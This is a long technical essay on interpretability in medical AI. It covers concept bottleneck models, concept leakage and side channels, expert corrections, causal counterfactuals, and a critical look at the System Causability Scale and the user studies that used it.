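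If a classifier can predict the scanner's maker from an embedding, the embedding contains that information, but the network's diagnosis may not depend on it. Suppose the diagnosis is a linear score $w^\top z$, and the scanner shifts the embedding along a direction $v$. The shift changes the score by a multiple of $w^\top v$. If this product is zero, the scanner has no effect on the score, even if another classifier can easily detect it. Similarly, a feature may correlate almost perfectly with ballooning, a concept doctors care about, and still have no weight in the network's diagnosis.

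A correlation can also mislead researchers about which concept a network uses. Ballooned cells and scars often occur together in advanced fatty liver disease, so a feature that tracks scars will correlate with ballooning. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need slides in which one occurs without the other, or would have to change the feature and observe what happens to the network's answer.

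In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied a fault in medical models that answer questions about X-rays. A model may answer "no" when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but "yes" when asked whether it shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Across nine models, rewording the question changed between 3% and 37% of answers. In a small version of MedGemma, they found a sparse feature whose activity correlated with how a question was framed, and collected 158 cases in which the answer had flipped.

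They then removed the feature's contribution from the model's internal activity and ran the rest of the computation. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", so the model uses the feature. But it fully reversed only 15% of the flips, so other parts of the model also contribute. Holding the feature at a fixed value during normal use reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

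The correlation alone could not have given these numbers, since a feature with the same correlation might have accounted for all of the flips or none of them. The feature's name is less certain than its effect, because removing the feature would have had the same effect whatever it was called. People chose "framing of the question" to describe a pattern of activity, and the feature may respond to other things that happened not to vary in the 158 cases.

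## Models built on expert concepts and what-if questions

Researchers can build a network around human concepts instead of searching for them in a finished one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people who use models for high-stakes decisions should choose ones that are understandable by construction. A post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and its user can't tell which cases those are.

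An explanation can also agree closely with a model's outputs without describing what the model computes. Rudin imagines a program that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because race correlates with both, a second model could use race to reproduce many of these predictions. Someone who relied on the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the program predicts an arrest because the person is black. This is a convincing criticism of explanations that imitate a whole model, but it is weaker against partial explanations, since a statement such as "asthma lowers this patient's score" can be true without predicting every output.

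Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors.

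Holzinger rejects Rudin's advice because it would rule out the best-performing systems. One of his examples is a network that learned from about 130,000 clinical images to classify skin lesions at least as well as dermatologists. But he thinks a readable model, such as a decision tree built on the features that experts use, could serve as a reference for checking a less readable system.

Rudin's best examples come from tables whose columns already have names, while Holzinger's come from images, where the inputs are pixels. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains for images, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Concept bottleneck models are a good test of this claim.

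### A network with named units

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into named concepts, and a label predictor $f$ computes the answer from these alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The idea predates deep learning's success, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to apply it to almost any modern network. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match an expert's label for its concept. Experts have to label only the training images.

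Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the experts' concept labels and never sees the predictions of $g$. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

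where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_C$ the error in each concept, and $\lambda$ how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose units merely carry the names of concepts.

The advantage over an ordinary network is concept intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept and lets the model recompute its answer. Suppose a model for liver biopsies uses the invented score

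$$S = 3 \times \text{ballooning} + 2 \times \text{inflammation} + \text{fat} - 4$$

and diagnoses steatohepatitis if $S$ is positive. For one biopsy, it predicts 0.2 for ballooning, 0.9 for inflammation and 1 for fat, so $S = -0.6$, which corresponds to a probability of 35%. A pathologist notices ballooned cells that the model has missed and changes 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 1.8 and the probability to 86%, so the diagnosis changes. She can also see why it changed, because ballooning has the largest weight.

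She can't see why the model missed the ballooned cells, because $g$ is an ordinary deep network. A concept bottleneck model is therefore a compromise between Rudin's position and Holzinger's. People can inspect how it gets from concepts to a diagnosis, but not how it gets from pixels to concepts.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The root-mean-square error was 0.42 to 0.44 for the bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the bottleneck models misclassified 20% to 24% of the images and the ordinary network 17.5%.

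The knee result supports Rudin, but knees are a favourable case, since radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The bottleneck can also help when a misleading clue stops being reliable. In a version of the bird task, Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. This is probably because many species share a concept such as a black wing, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

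Koh and colleagues also simulated interventions on the knee X-rays. Replacing just two predicted concepts with their "true" values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These values came from the dataset, and most were one radiologist's readings. No radiologist reviewed the model's output to decide what to correct, and Koh and colleagues say that a claim about real collaboration would need careful studies with people.

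The training method affected how well corrections worked. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, since its label predictor had learned from true values. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly less accurate after corrections. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this last result, which suggests that the most readable label predictor may not be the easiest to correct.

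### Information that leaks through a concept

In theory, a concept bottleneck passes on only information about its concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with knee models trained on a single concept each. The comparison was a prediction of the grade from the true value of that concept.

| Source of the single concept | Typical error across the ten concepts |
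|---|---|
| True value | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 |

The joint model's single number predicts the grade much better than the true concept can, so it must contain further information about the knee, a problem called concept leakage. The joint model did almost as well with one leaky concept as with all ten, where its error was 0.42. With the true values of all ten concepts, the error was only 0.16, so most of the models' remaining error came from recognising the concepts.

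Leakage can occur even when a model's concept predictions are accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose two biopsies both contain fat, but only the second has steatohepatitis. A jointly trained network outputs 0.6 for fat in the first and 0.9 in the second. Both values round to "fat present", so both count as correct. A label predictor that diagnoses steatohepatitis when the fat value is above 0.75 then gets both diagnoses right, using a difference that has nothing to do with whether fat is present. If a pathologist confirms the fat in the first biopsy by entering 1, the model's diagnosis changes to steatohepatitis, which is wrong.

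Concept values can leak information about the label even when the concepts are irrelevant to it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that has to tell odd from even digits using only the concepts "4" and "5", on a dataset that contains neither digit. The true value of both concepts is always "no", which can't help, yet the label was easier to predict from the model's graded values than from yes-or-no ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an accuracy of 99.5% with graded concepts and 48.6% with yes-or-no concepts on one artificial dataset.

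Rounding every concept to yes or no before the label predictor receives it is the obvious way to reduce leakage, but it also discards legitimate information about how certain the model is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding an ad hoc bottleneck. Some leakage can also remain, because ten yes-or-no values can form 1,024 patterns. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about images of digits.

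Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for individual concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in the independent model, which had little reason to leak. They acknowledge that heatmaps may be unsuitable for this purpose. Another explanation is that Koh and colleagues' version of the bird data gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. Anything that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern, so a network can predict the concept correctly without using the wing.

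### Side channels

A strict bottleneck is inaccurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. In formal terms, the list is complete if

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0,$$

which means that once the concepts $C$ are known, the image $X$ contains almost no further information about the answer $Y$. Few medical lists are likely to meet this condition, since experts would have to foresee every relevant feature and label it in thousands of images.

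Many later models therefore add a side channel, an extra list of unnamed numbers $z$ computed from the image and passed to the label predictor, so that $\hat y = f(\hat c, z)$. According to *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025), such models are often about as accurate as ordinary networks, whatever concepts they use. But the label predictor can then work without using the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel also interferes with corrections. If a pathologist sets ballooning to zero but $z$ still contains information about ballooned cells, the diagnosis may not change, and she may wrongly conclude that ballooning did not affect it.

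Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing $z$ with a value that is unrelated to the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the answer stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = P(\hat y_{\text{with } z} = \hat y_{\text{without } z}).$$

A score of 60% means that four answers in ten change when the side channel stops carrying information. (With 1,000 test images, their bound guarantees this figure to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, although they give 2 in their own example.) They found that leading models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing this dependence during training reduces it.

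Even a complete list of concepts may not be enough if the label predictor is too simple. Suppose a sample is abnormal when exactly one of two findings, $c_1$ and $c_2$, is present. No weighted sum of the two follows this rule, but if a side channel supplies $z = 1$ when both are present and $0$ otherwise, then $c_1 + c_2 - 2z$ gives the right answer. The formula looks readable, but $z$ is not a named concept. Debot and Marra conclude that models with simpler label predictors may rely more on their side channels. Requiring a readable formula may therefore make its inputs harder to interpret.

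Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should accept some leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage must lose accuracy, while a model with leakage can still respond properly to corrections. He suggests training the model to give the right answer when all its concepts are set to their true values. Leakage is then "benign" if it raises accuracy without making the model respond wrongly to corrections.

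This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools, but a weaker one of their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. That seems to confuse explaining the model with explaining the animal. A leak-free model without a concept for scales will often misclassify reptiles, but its listed concepts will still account for each of its answers. A leaky model's listed concepts don't fully account for its answers, so a doctor who reads the list has an incomplete account of the model even when the model is right.

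### Robots with a known rule

Real datasets make it hard to find out why a correction fails, because nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring What Matters* that 72 of 123 papers on these models used the bird photographs, where correcting a wing colour has no clear practical purpose. They therefore generated pictures of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule links the type to body parts such as the shape of the feet and the presence of knees.

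An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model before and after correction of every concept it was uncertain about. The corrections came from the true labels, from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, or from a language model given the image.

| Concepts in the model | No corrections | True labels | Simulated expert | Language model |
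|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by software | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |

The bottleneck model clearly outperformed the ordinary network only when the corrections to the ideal list were perfect. The simulated expert did better by correcting at most one concept (88.6%) than by correcting all of them, because each further answer had a one in five chance of being wrong. Even with at most one correction, the model only roughly matched the ordinary network. Studies that take all corrections from true labels may therefore greatly overstate what a fallible doctor would achieve.

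Average accuracy isn't enough to judge whoever makes the corrections either. Like the simulated expert, the language model was right about 80% of the time, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the expert's 42%. Most of its errors concerned the robots' knees, which needed correcting most often because the bottleneck model couldn't recognise them either. Doctors may have the same problem if the findings that confuse a network are also hard for people to see.

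The annotator's list failed because the training sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, so the list had no concept for the other four. Even after all listed concepts were corrected, the model correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the rest. With this list, three more elaborate designs that pass extra information from the image to the label predictor also did not beat the ordinary network. In one of them, a separate classifier could recover the foot shape from the embeddings of the unfamiliar robots with 99% accuracy, but the model had not learned to use that information.

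Software labels caused the largest failure, in which correcting the concepts lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Skirzyński and colleagues found the reason by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed no concept from present to absent or back, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact values between 0 and 1, as in the example of the two fatty livers. The same drop occurred on two real datasets.

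Expert knowledge can also do harm if it is applied in the wrong place. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who forbids the model from giving knees a negative weight, which seems sensible because both types of robot can have knees. The constraint raised accuracy before corrections because the model stopped using a concept it could not recognise. But the true weight was negative, and correcting all concepts added only 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8.

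Their other benchmark is much more favourable to Rudin. Models had to check handwritten Sudoku boards and pass uncertain ones to a person, while staying 99% accurate on the rest. A bottleneck model with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks handled 80% of the boards without help, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. A Sudoku board is valid exactly when all 27 conditions hold, so the list of concepts is complete. Checking whether a form is complete may be similar, but few diagnoses can be defined by a complete list of conditions.

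### Tumours in the brain, breast and lung

Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, looks like a good candidate for a concept bottleneck, because doctors judge its response to treatment by the published RANO 2.0 criteria. A new lesion or growth of at least 40% in volume counts as progression, and shrinkage of at least 65% counts as a partial response. The criteria set similar thresholds for the tumour's diameters.

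In *TRACE*, Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) built these criteria into a model that compares two brain scans. A network predicts the tumour's measurements on each scan. Fixed formulas then compute the percentage changes and check the thresholds, and a small network chooses one of four categories. If a doctor corrects a volume, the percentages that depend on it update automatically.

The dataset contained 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. TRACE reached a macro F1 of 0.48, a measure that counts every category equally, however rare, and has a perfect score of 1. Three published opaque models, which don't use concepts, had scored higher, at 0.50 to 0.62, and a bottleneck model that discovered its own concepts scored 0.25. TRACE's results varied so much between groups of patients that the smaller differences mean little.

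Applying the published thresholds directly to the reference measurements scored only 0.35 and missed 41% of the progressions. Tarek and colleagues suspect that the doctors who assigned the categories also considered factors such as steroid treatment and the patient's condition. If so, the list of concepts is incomplete even for a task with an official rulebook. TRACE's final network may make up for some of the missing concepts with leaked information. It has no direct access to the scans, but it receives an embedding for each predicted measurement, and Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these embeddings may carry more than the measurement.

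They then replaced up to eight concepts with their reference values. The average macro F1 over one to eight corrections was 0.58 when they began with the most helpful concepts and 0.39 when they chose concepts at random. With random choices, performance fell below that of the uncorrected model once they had corrected more than two concepts.

True information can make a model worse, which Tarek and colleagues attribute to inconsistencies between related concepts. Suppose a tumour measures 20 cubic centimetres on both scans, but the model estimates 10 on both. The errors cancel, and the model correctly reports no change. If a doctor corrects only the second volume, the tumour appears to have doubled and the answer becomes "progression". Correcting both volumes would restore the right answer. An interface should probably ask doctors to correct related measurements together rather than one at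 a time.

Even the favourable result is far from clinical practice. Tarek and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on the same group of patients, which a doctor could not know in advance. The reference volumes used for the corrections came from tumour outlines that a segmentation program drew automatically, not from a clinician, so the experiment simulates a doctor who always agrees with that program.

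For cancers of the breast and lung, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, tried to reduce the number of concept labels that radiologists have to provide. In their main example, only 10% of patients had such labels. For the others, the model learned from how often each concept occurs in benign and in malignant cases. The same kind of statistics set the starting weight of each concept in the diagnosis:

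$$w_k = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 1) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 0),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% of lesions with spiky edges are malignant, and 20% of those without, spiky edges start with a weight of $1.39 - (-1.39) = 2.77$. This stays close to clinical reasoning, and the diagnoses were nearly as accurate as those of an ordinary network. Ma and Gilhuijs then replaced every wrong concept with its true label.

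| Task | AUROC with predicted concepts | AUROC with corrected concepts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

The large gain for lung nodules is probably misleading. In that dataset, "malignant" means that radiologists gave the nodule a high median rating for malignancy, and most of the concept labels are also median ratings by radiologists. Correcting the concepts therefore gives the model part of the judgement it is supposed to predict. A similar gain in predicting biopsy results would be more convincing.

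For breast masses, the small gain suggests that the diagnosis depends only weakly on whether the concepts are right. Another result supports this. With few or no concept labels, a standard bottleneck model recognised the concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.585, not far above chance, but reached 0.819 for the diagnosis. The improved model recognised the concepts much better (0.716) but was hardly better at the diagnosis (0.825). Leakage would explain this, though Ma and Gilhuijs did not test for it. They note that their corrections assume somebody already knows which concepts are wrong.

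### What if the patient had been different

Correcting a concept changes only the model's description of a patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the prediction, even if causing or curing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

In his programme for causability, Holzinger proposes combining images, patient histories and molecular data such as genomics, because no single type of data captures a disease. One method he recommends, Similarity Network Fusion, builds a network of similar patients for each type of data and merges the networks into one. Another compares patients by where their molecular alterations lie in known biological pathways. *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler* (Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues, 2022) extends the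 plan to neural networks that operate on graphs, and to causal models.

In a typical graph network, each node $v$, such as a gene or a finding on a slide, has an embedding $h_v$ that the network updates using the embeddings of the neighbouring nodes:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W h_v + V \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big).$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are learned weights, $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A doctor could see from the graph that a diagnosis drew on a particular gene and a particular finding. But each node's embedding is still a list of unnamed numbers, so the graph shows which things are connected but not what the network has computed about them.

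The doctor would explore such a system by asking questions. Holzinger's examples are "why are the cells smaller and closer together" and "what if the cells are slightly bigger". The system would generate counterfactuals and link them into "counterfactual paths", a graph whose nodes are features. Ideally, these paths would match the decision trees that doctors already use. A program could also condense many decision trees into one for the doctor to study and amend.

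Holzinger counts it as an advantage that a program can generate counterfactuals for any classifier after training. But such counterfactuals describe the classifier, as in the earlier example of the slide with 4% fat. For questions about the patient, one needs a structural causal model, which gives an equation for each variable:

$$X_r := f_r(X_{pa(r)}, U_r).$$

Here $X_{pa(r)}$ are the direct causes of $X_r$, and $U_r$ stands for everything else that affects it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a patient's daily drinks $D$ affect liver fat $F$, which in turn affects the share $B$ of ballooned cells, both in per cent:

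$$F = 2D + U_F, \qquad B = 0.5F + U_B.$$

Suppose a patient has 10 drinks a day, 30% fat and 20% ballooned cells. The equations give $U_F = 10$ and $U_B = 5$. If we keep these values but set $D$ to 0, fat falls to 10% and ballooned cells fall to $0.5 \times 10 + 5 = 10\%$.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses steatohepatitis whenever $F + B$ is above 25. If a user changes fat to 10% and leaves $B$ at 20, the total is $10 + 20 = 30$, and the diagnosis stays. If the same patient had not been drinking, the total would have been $10 + 10 = 20$, and the classifier would not have diagnosed steatohepatitis. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who used the first to judge the effect of drinking would conclude that giving it up could not have helped.

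Someone must know the equations, but Holzinger and colleagues write in 2022 that a causal model covering all the factors behind an outcome is typically missing. Researchers had built and tested several components of the programme separately, including the tools for merging patient networks. But Holzinger's 2021 article contains no experiment with the combined system or with doctors, and the 2022 article is a position paper on what future research should achieve.

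TRACE puts a small part of the idea into practice, since experts specified its graph and a correction spreads along the links. The links are arithmetic, so when a doctor corrects a volume, TRACE can recalculate how much the tumour has grown. But it has no equation for how the tumour would have responded to a different treatment.

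## Questionnaires and the System Causability Scale

A concept bottleneck model gives its user named concepts to inspect and correct, but nobody can tell from the model alone whether a doctor understands it any better. The easiest way to find out is to ask the doctor, and Holzinger and colleagues designed the System Causability Scale (SCS) for this purpose. They based it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that John Brooke devised at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986 and that researchers now use for many kinds of products.

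### Ten items and one score

Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the worked example, a physician rated the Framingham tool, which calculates heart risk from seven inputs.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Physician's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data included all known relevant causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
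| 3. I could get more or less detail when I wanted it | 5 |
| 4. I needed no help to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
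| 10. The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings $r_i$ divided by the highest possible sum:

$$\mathrm{SCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i = \frac{43}{50} = 0.86.$$

The lowest rating is 1, so the worst possible result is 10/50, or 0.20, and this score can't be read as a percentage. A user who is neutral about everything gives 0.60. The usability scale subtracts the minimum first, so its scores run from 0 to 100 and neutral answers give 50. On that range, the Framingham tool would score $100 \times (43-10)/40 = 82.5$.

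Later users of the SCS have overlooked the difference. *APOLLO* (2024), a study of warnings about phishing emails, states that dividing by 50 puts the score between 0 and 1. Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, make the same assumption and add their own thresholds. They recommend either revising the model or redesigning its display for a score between 0.5 and 0.7, and doing both for a score below 0.5. But an average answer of 2.5, only slightly below neutral, gives a score of 0.5.

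Alabi and colleagues' own online tool, which predicts whether tongue cancer will return, scored 0.74. The eleven respondents were five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon, so few were the clinicians who would use it with patients. An unsound model can come with perfectly consistent explanations, so item 7, on inconsistencies, can't measure whether the model is sound, although Alabi and colleagues treat it as if it does.

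The wording of the items also affects the score. Brooke made half the statements in his usability scale favourable and half unfavourable, so someone who ticks "agree" for every item gives a product 50 out of 100. On the SCS, agreement always counts in favour of the explanation, so the same person gives it 0.80, equivalent to 75 on the usability scale. A polite or hurried doctor can therefore give a good score without thinking about the explanation.

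Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The answers have an order, but adding them up assumes that the steps between them are equal.

### Causality as two items out of ten

Only items 1 and 5 mention causes. A user could strongly disagree with both, strongly agree with the other eight, and still score the explanation 42/50, or 0.84, one point below the Framingham tool. Causability by definition requires causal understanding, but high ratings for speed and adjustable detail can make up for a lack of it in the SCS.

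The two causal items are also hard to interpret. Item 1 assumes that the user knows all the relevant causes and can notice a missing one. On item 5, the physician who gave the Framingham tool a 5 for causality probably brought much of that understanding from medical school, since the tool predicts disease from statistical associations. The rating doesn't distinguish between what a user learned from the explanation and what they already knew.

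The original paper does not test the scale's reliability. It reports only the one physician's ratings and plans for an evaluation study. It also notes that later research split the usability scale into two factors, how usable a product is and how easy it is to learn. The SCS may also measure several things at once, in which case two systems with the same total might have little in common.

Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, carried out one of the few later checks. They had the items translated into Italian and back, then asked 15 experts whether each item was necessary, merely useful, or unnecessary. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call an item necessary, its content validity ratio is

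$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2},$$

which is 1 if all of them do and 0 if half do. Attanasio and Mortezapour required at least 0.49. Item 8, on whether most people would learn quickly, got 0.08, and they dropped it. That seems right, because an explanation for pathologists can be excellent even if most people would never understand it.

The item on causality scored 0.55, the lowest of the nine they kept, and they reworded it to refer to cause and effect. With 15 experts, a score of 0.55 is impossible, since 11 votes give 0.47 and 12 give 0.60. Perhaps some experts skipped the item, or the figure is a misprint. Either way, about one vote fewer would have removed the item closest to the idea of causability.

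Five students then thought aloud while filling in the new version, and they understood it. Attanasio and Mortezapour describe this version as ready for use but warn that its reliability over time is untested. Their work gives some evidence that Italians can understand the items and that experts find most of them relevant. They did not examine whether people with high scores understand a system better than people with low ones.

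The scale now exists in versions of different lengths, which makes scores hard to compare. The Italian version has nine items and divides the sum by 45. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, on detecting faked videos, adds five questions to the original ten.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Ratings are more informative when researchers also record what the raters did. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) does this in two studies of concept bottleneck models. Users could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's answer change.

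The first study had 12 participants with dermatology expertise, from trainees to consultants. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 skin concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the photographs. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

The clinicians gave the system an SCS score of 0.68, and their average rating for the item on causality was 3.00, which is neutral. Furby and colleagues call 0.68 an average response and cite the SCS paper, but the figure appears to come from that paper's account of the usability scale, where 68 out of 100 is average. A usability score of 68 would correspond to 0.744 on the SCS, and the clinicians' 0.68 would correspond to a usability score of 60. Even after conversion, the benchmark would be doubtful, because the two questionnaires have different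 items.

In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. In the rest, a model read the cards and recommended a move. One version recommended the best move in 98.9% of test cases, and another, trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, did so in 81.3%. Some players saw only the recommendation. Others also saw concepts, such as the total of their hand, and some of these players also had sliders, or both sliders and heatmaps.

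| Model and display | SCS | Agreement with the model | Share of best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, recommendation only | 0.74 | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate, with concepts | 0.78 | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Inaccurate, recommendation only | 0.71 | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Inaccurate, with concepts | 0.74 | 73.9% | 81.4% |

The players who saw only recommendations received no explanations, yet with the accurate model they rated "the explanations" at 0.74. That matched or exceeded the ratings from some groups that had concepts and sliders, and it was higher than the clinicians' rating of a system that did provide explanations. A developer who tested only the display with concepts could have reported its 0.78 as a success, although the concepts added only 0.04, or two points out of 50. Furby and colleagues suggest that the scores are similar because each player saw only one version and had nothing to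 compare it with.

Of these four groups, the one that gave the highest ratings also played best, and the one that gave the lowest played worst. But with about 13 players in each group, this could be chance, and players may simply have given higher ratings to a model whose advice seemed good.

In the unaided first game, players chose the best move 74.4% of the time. Concepts seem to have helped them. Players with concepts agreed with the model more often than those with only its recommendation ($p = 0.036$) and made better moves ($p = 0.042$). However, both tests were one-tailed, and the usual two-tailed versions would give about 0.07 and 0.08.

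The sliders had less clear effects. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them. Furby and colleagues report that agreement with the model was 86.7% when players had moved a slider and 77.1% when they had not, and they interpret this as increased trust. But the 86.7% includes agreement with any answer the model gave while the player was moving the sliders. Agreement with its original answer was 76.7%, no higher than when players had not moved a slider, and agreement with its last answer was 83.3%. A player who disliked a recommendation could move the sliders until the model recommended something else, so agreement could increase because the model's answer had changed to match the player's opinion. Using the sliders did not significantly improve the players' moves.

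Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Clinicians agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on photographs where they left the sliders alone, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time where they used them. Since the model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly, Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians calibrate their trust. That conclusion is weak, because the clinicians chose when to use the sliders and may have done so when they already disagreed with the model. A doctor could also agree with 70% of a model's diagnoses and still accept the wrong ones.

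Accuracy was nearly the same for clinicians who used the sliders (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%). All the clinicians worked with the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them. Their corrections usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse. In Koh and colleagues' work on knee X-rays, by contrast, simulated corrections greatly reduced their model's errors. Furby and colleagues suspect that their own model weights the concepts differently than people do.

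The clinicians' ratings also show that similar totals can hide differences on individual questions. The group with heatmaps gave the system a total of 0.67 and the group without them 0.68. But the heatmap group rated its understanding of the explanations higher (4.20 against 3.33) and its control over the level of detail lower (2.60 against 3.67), and these differences largely cancelled out. The heatmap group also diagnosed more cases correctly (81.7% against 75.0%), though with six clinicians in each group this may be chance ($p = 0.09$).

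### Rating a rationale without the patient's record

In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) used part of the SCS to evaluate written explanations. Their system uses a patient's health records to predict outcomes such as death within a year. It selects the passages that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model writes a rationale that quotes them. Another program flags steps that look unreliable.

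The seven raters in the study by Li and colleagues were all medical students, though Li and colleagues call them clinical reviewers. Each student used a 30-item questionnaire to compare the system's rationales for 20 patients with free-form explanations from a language model and with the bare list of selected passages. The average ratings were 3.49 out of 5 for the full system, 3.34 for the free-form explanations and 2.71 for the list. Six of the seven students preferred the full system.

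These figures are averages over five groups of questions, not over all questions as Li and colleagues describe them. The single question on whether students would like to use the system frequently therefore counts as much as all 14 usability questions combined. If every question counts equally, the full system scores 3.61 and the free-form explanations 3.59, so the full system's lead almost disappears. The students' stated preference is better evidence for the full system than its average score.

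The results include only four of the ten SCS items, which Li and colleagues classify under usability. These items cover understanding the explanations in one's work, needing no support, using them with one's own knowledge, and learning to understand them quickly. Both items that mention causes are missing. The full system averaged 4.25 on the four items, which would look excellent as a causability score even though no student had answered a question about causality.

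In the survey, the students gave the full system 4.43 for understanding its explanations in the context of their work, but only 2.71 for understanding how it creates its recommendations. The rationales are in ordinary medical English, so a student can follow every sentence without learning how the network chose the passages or computed the risk.

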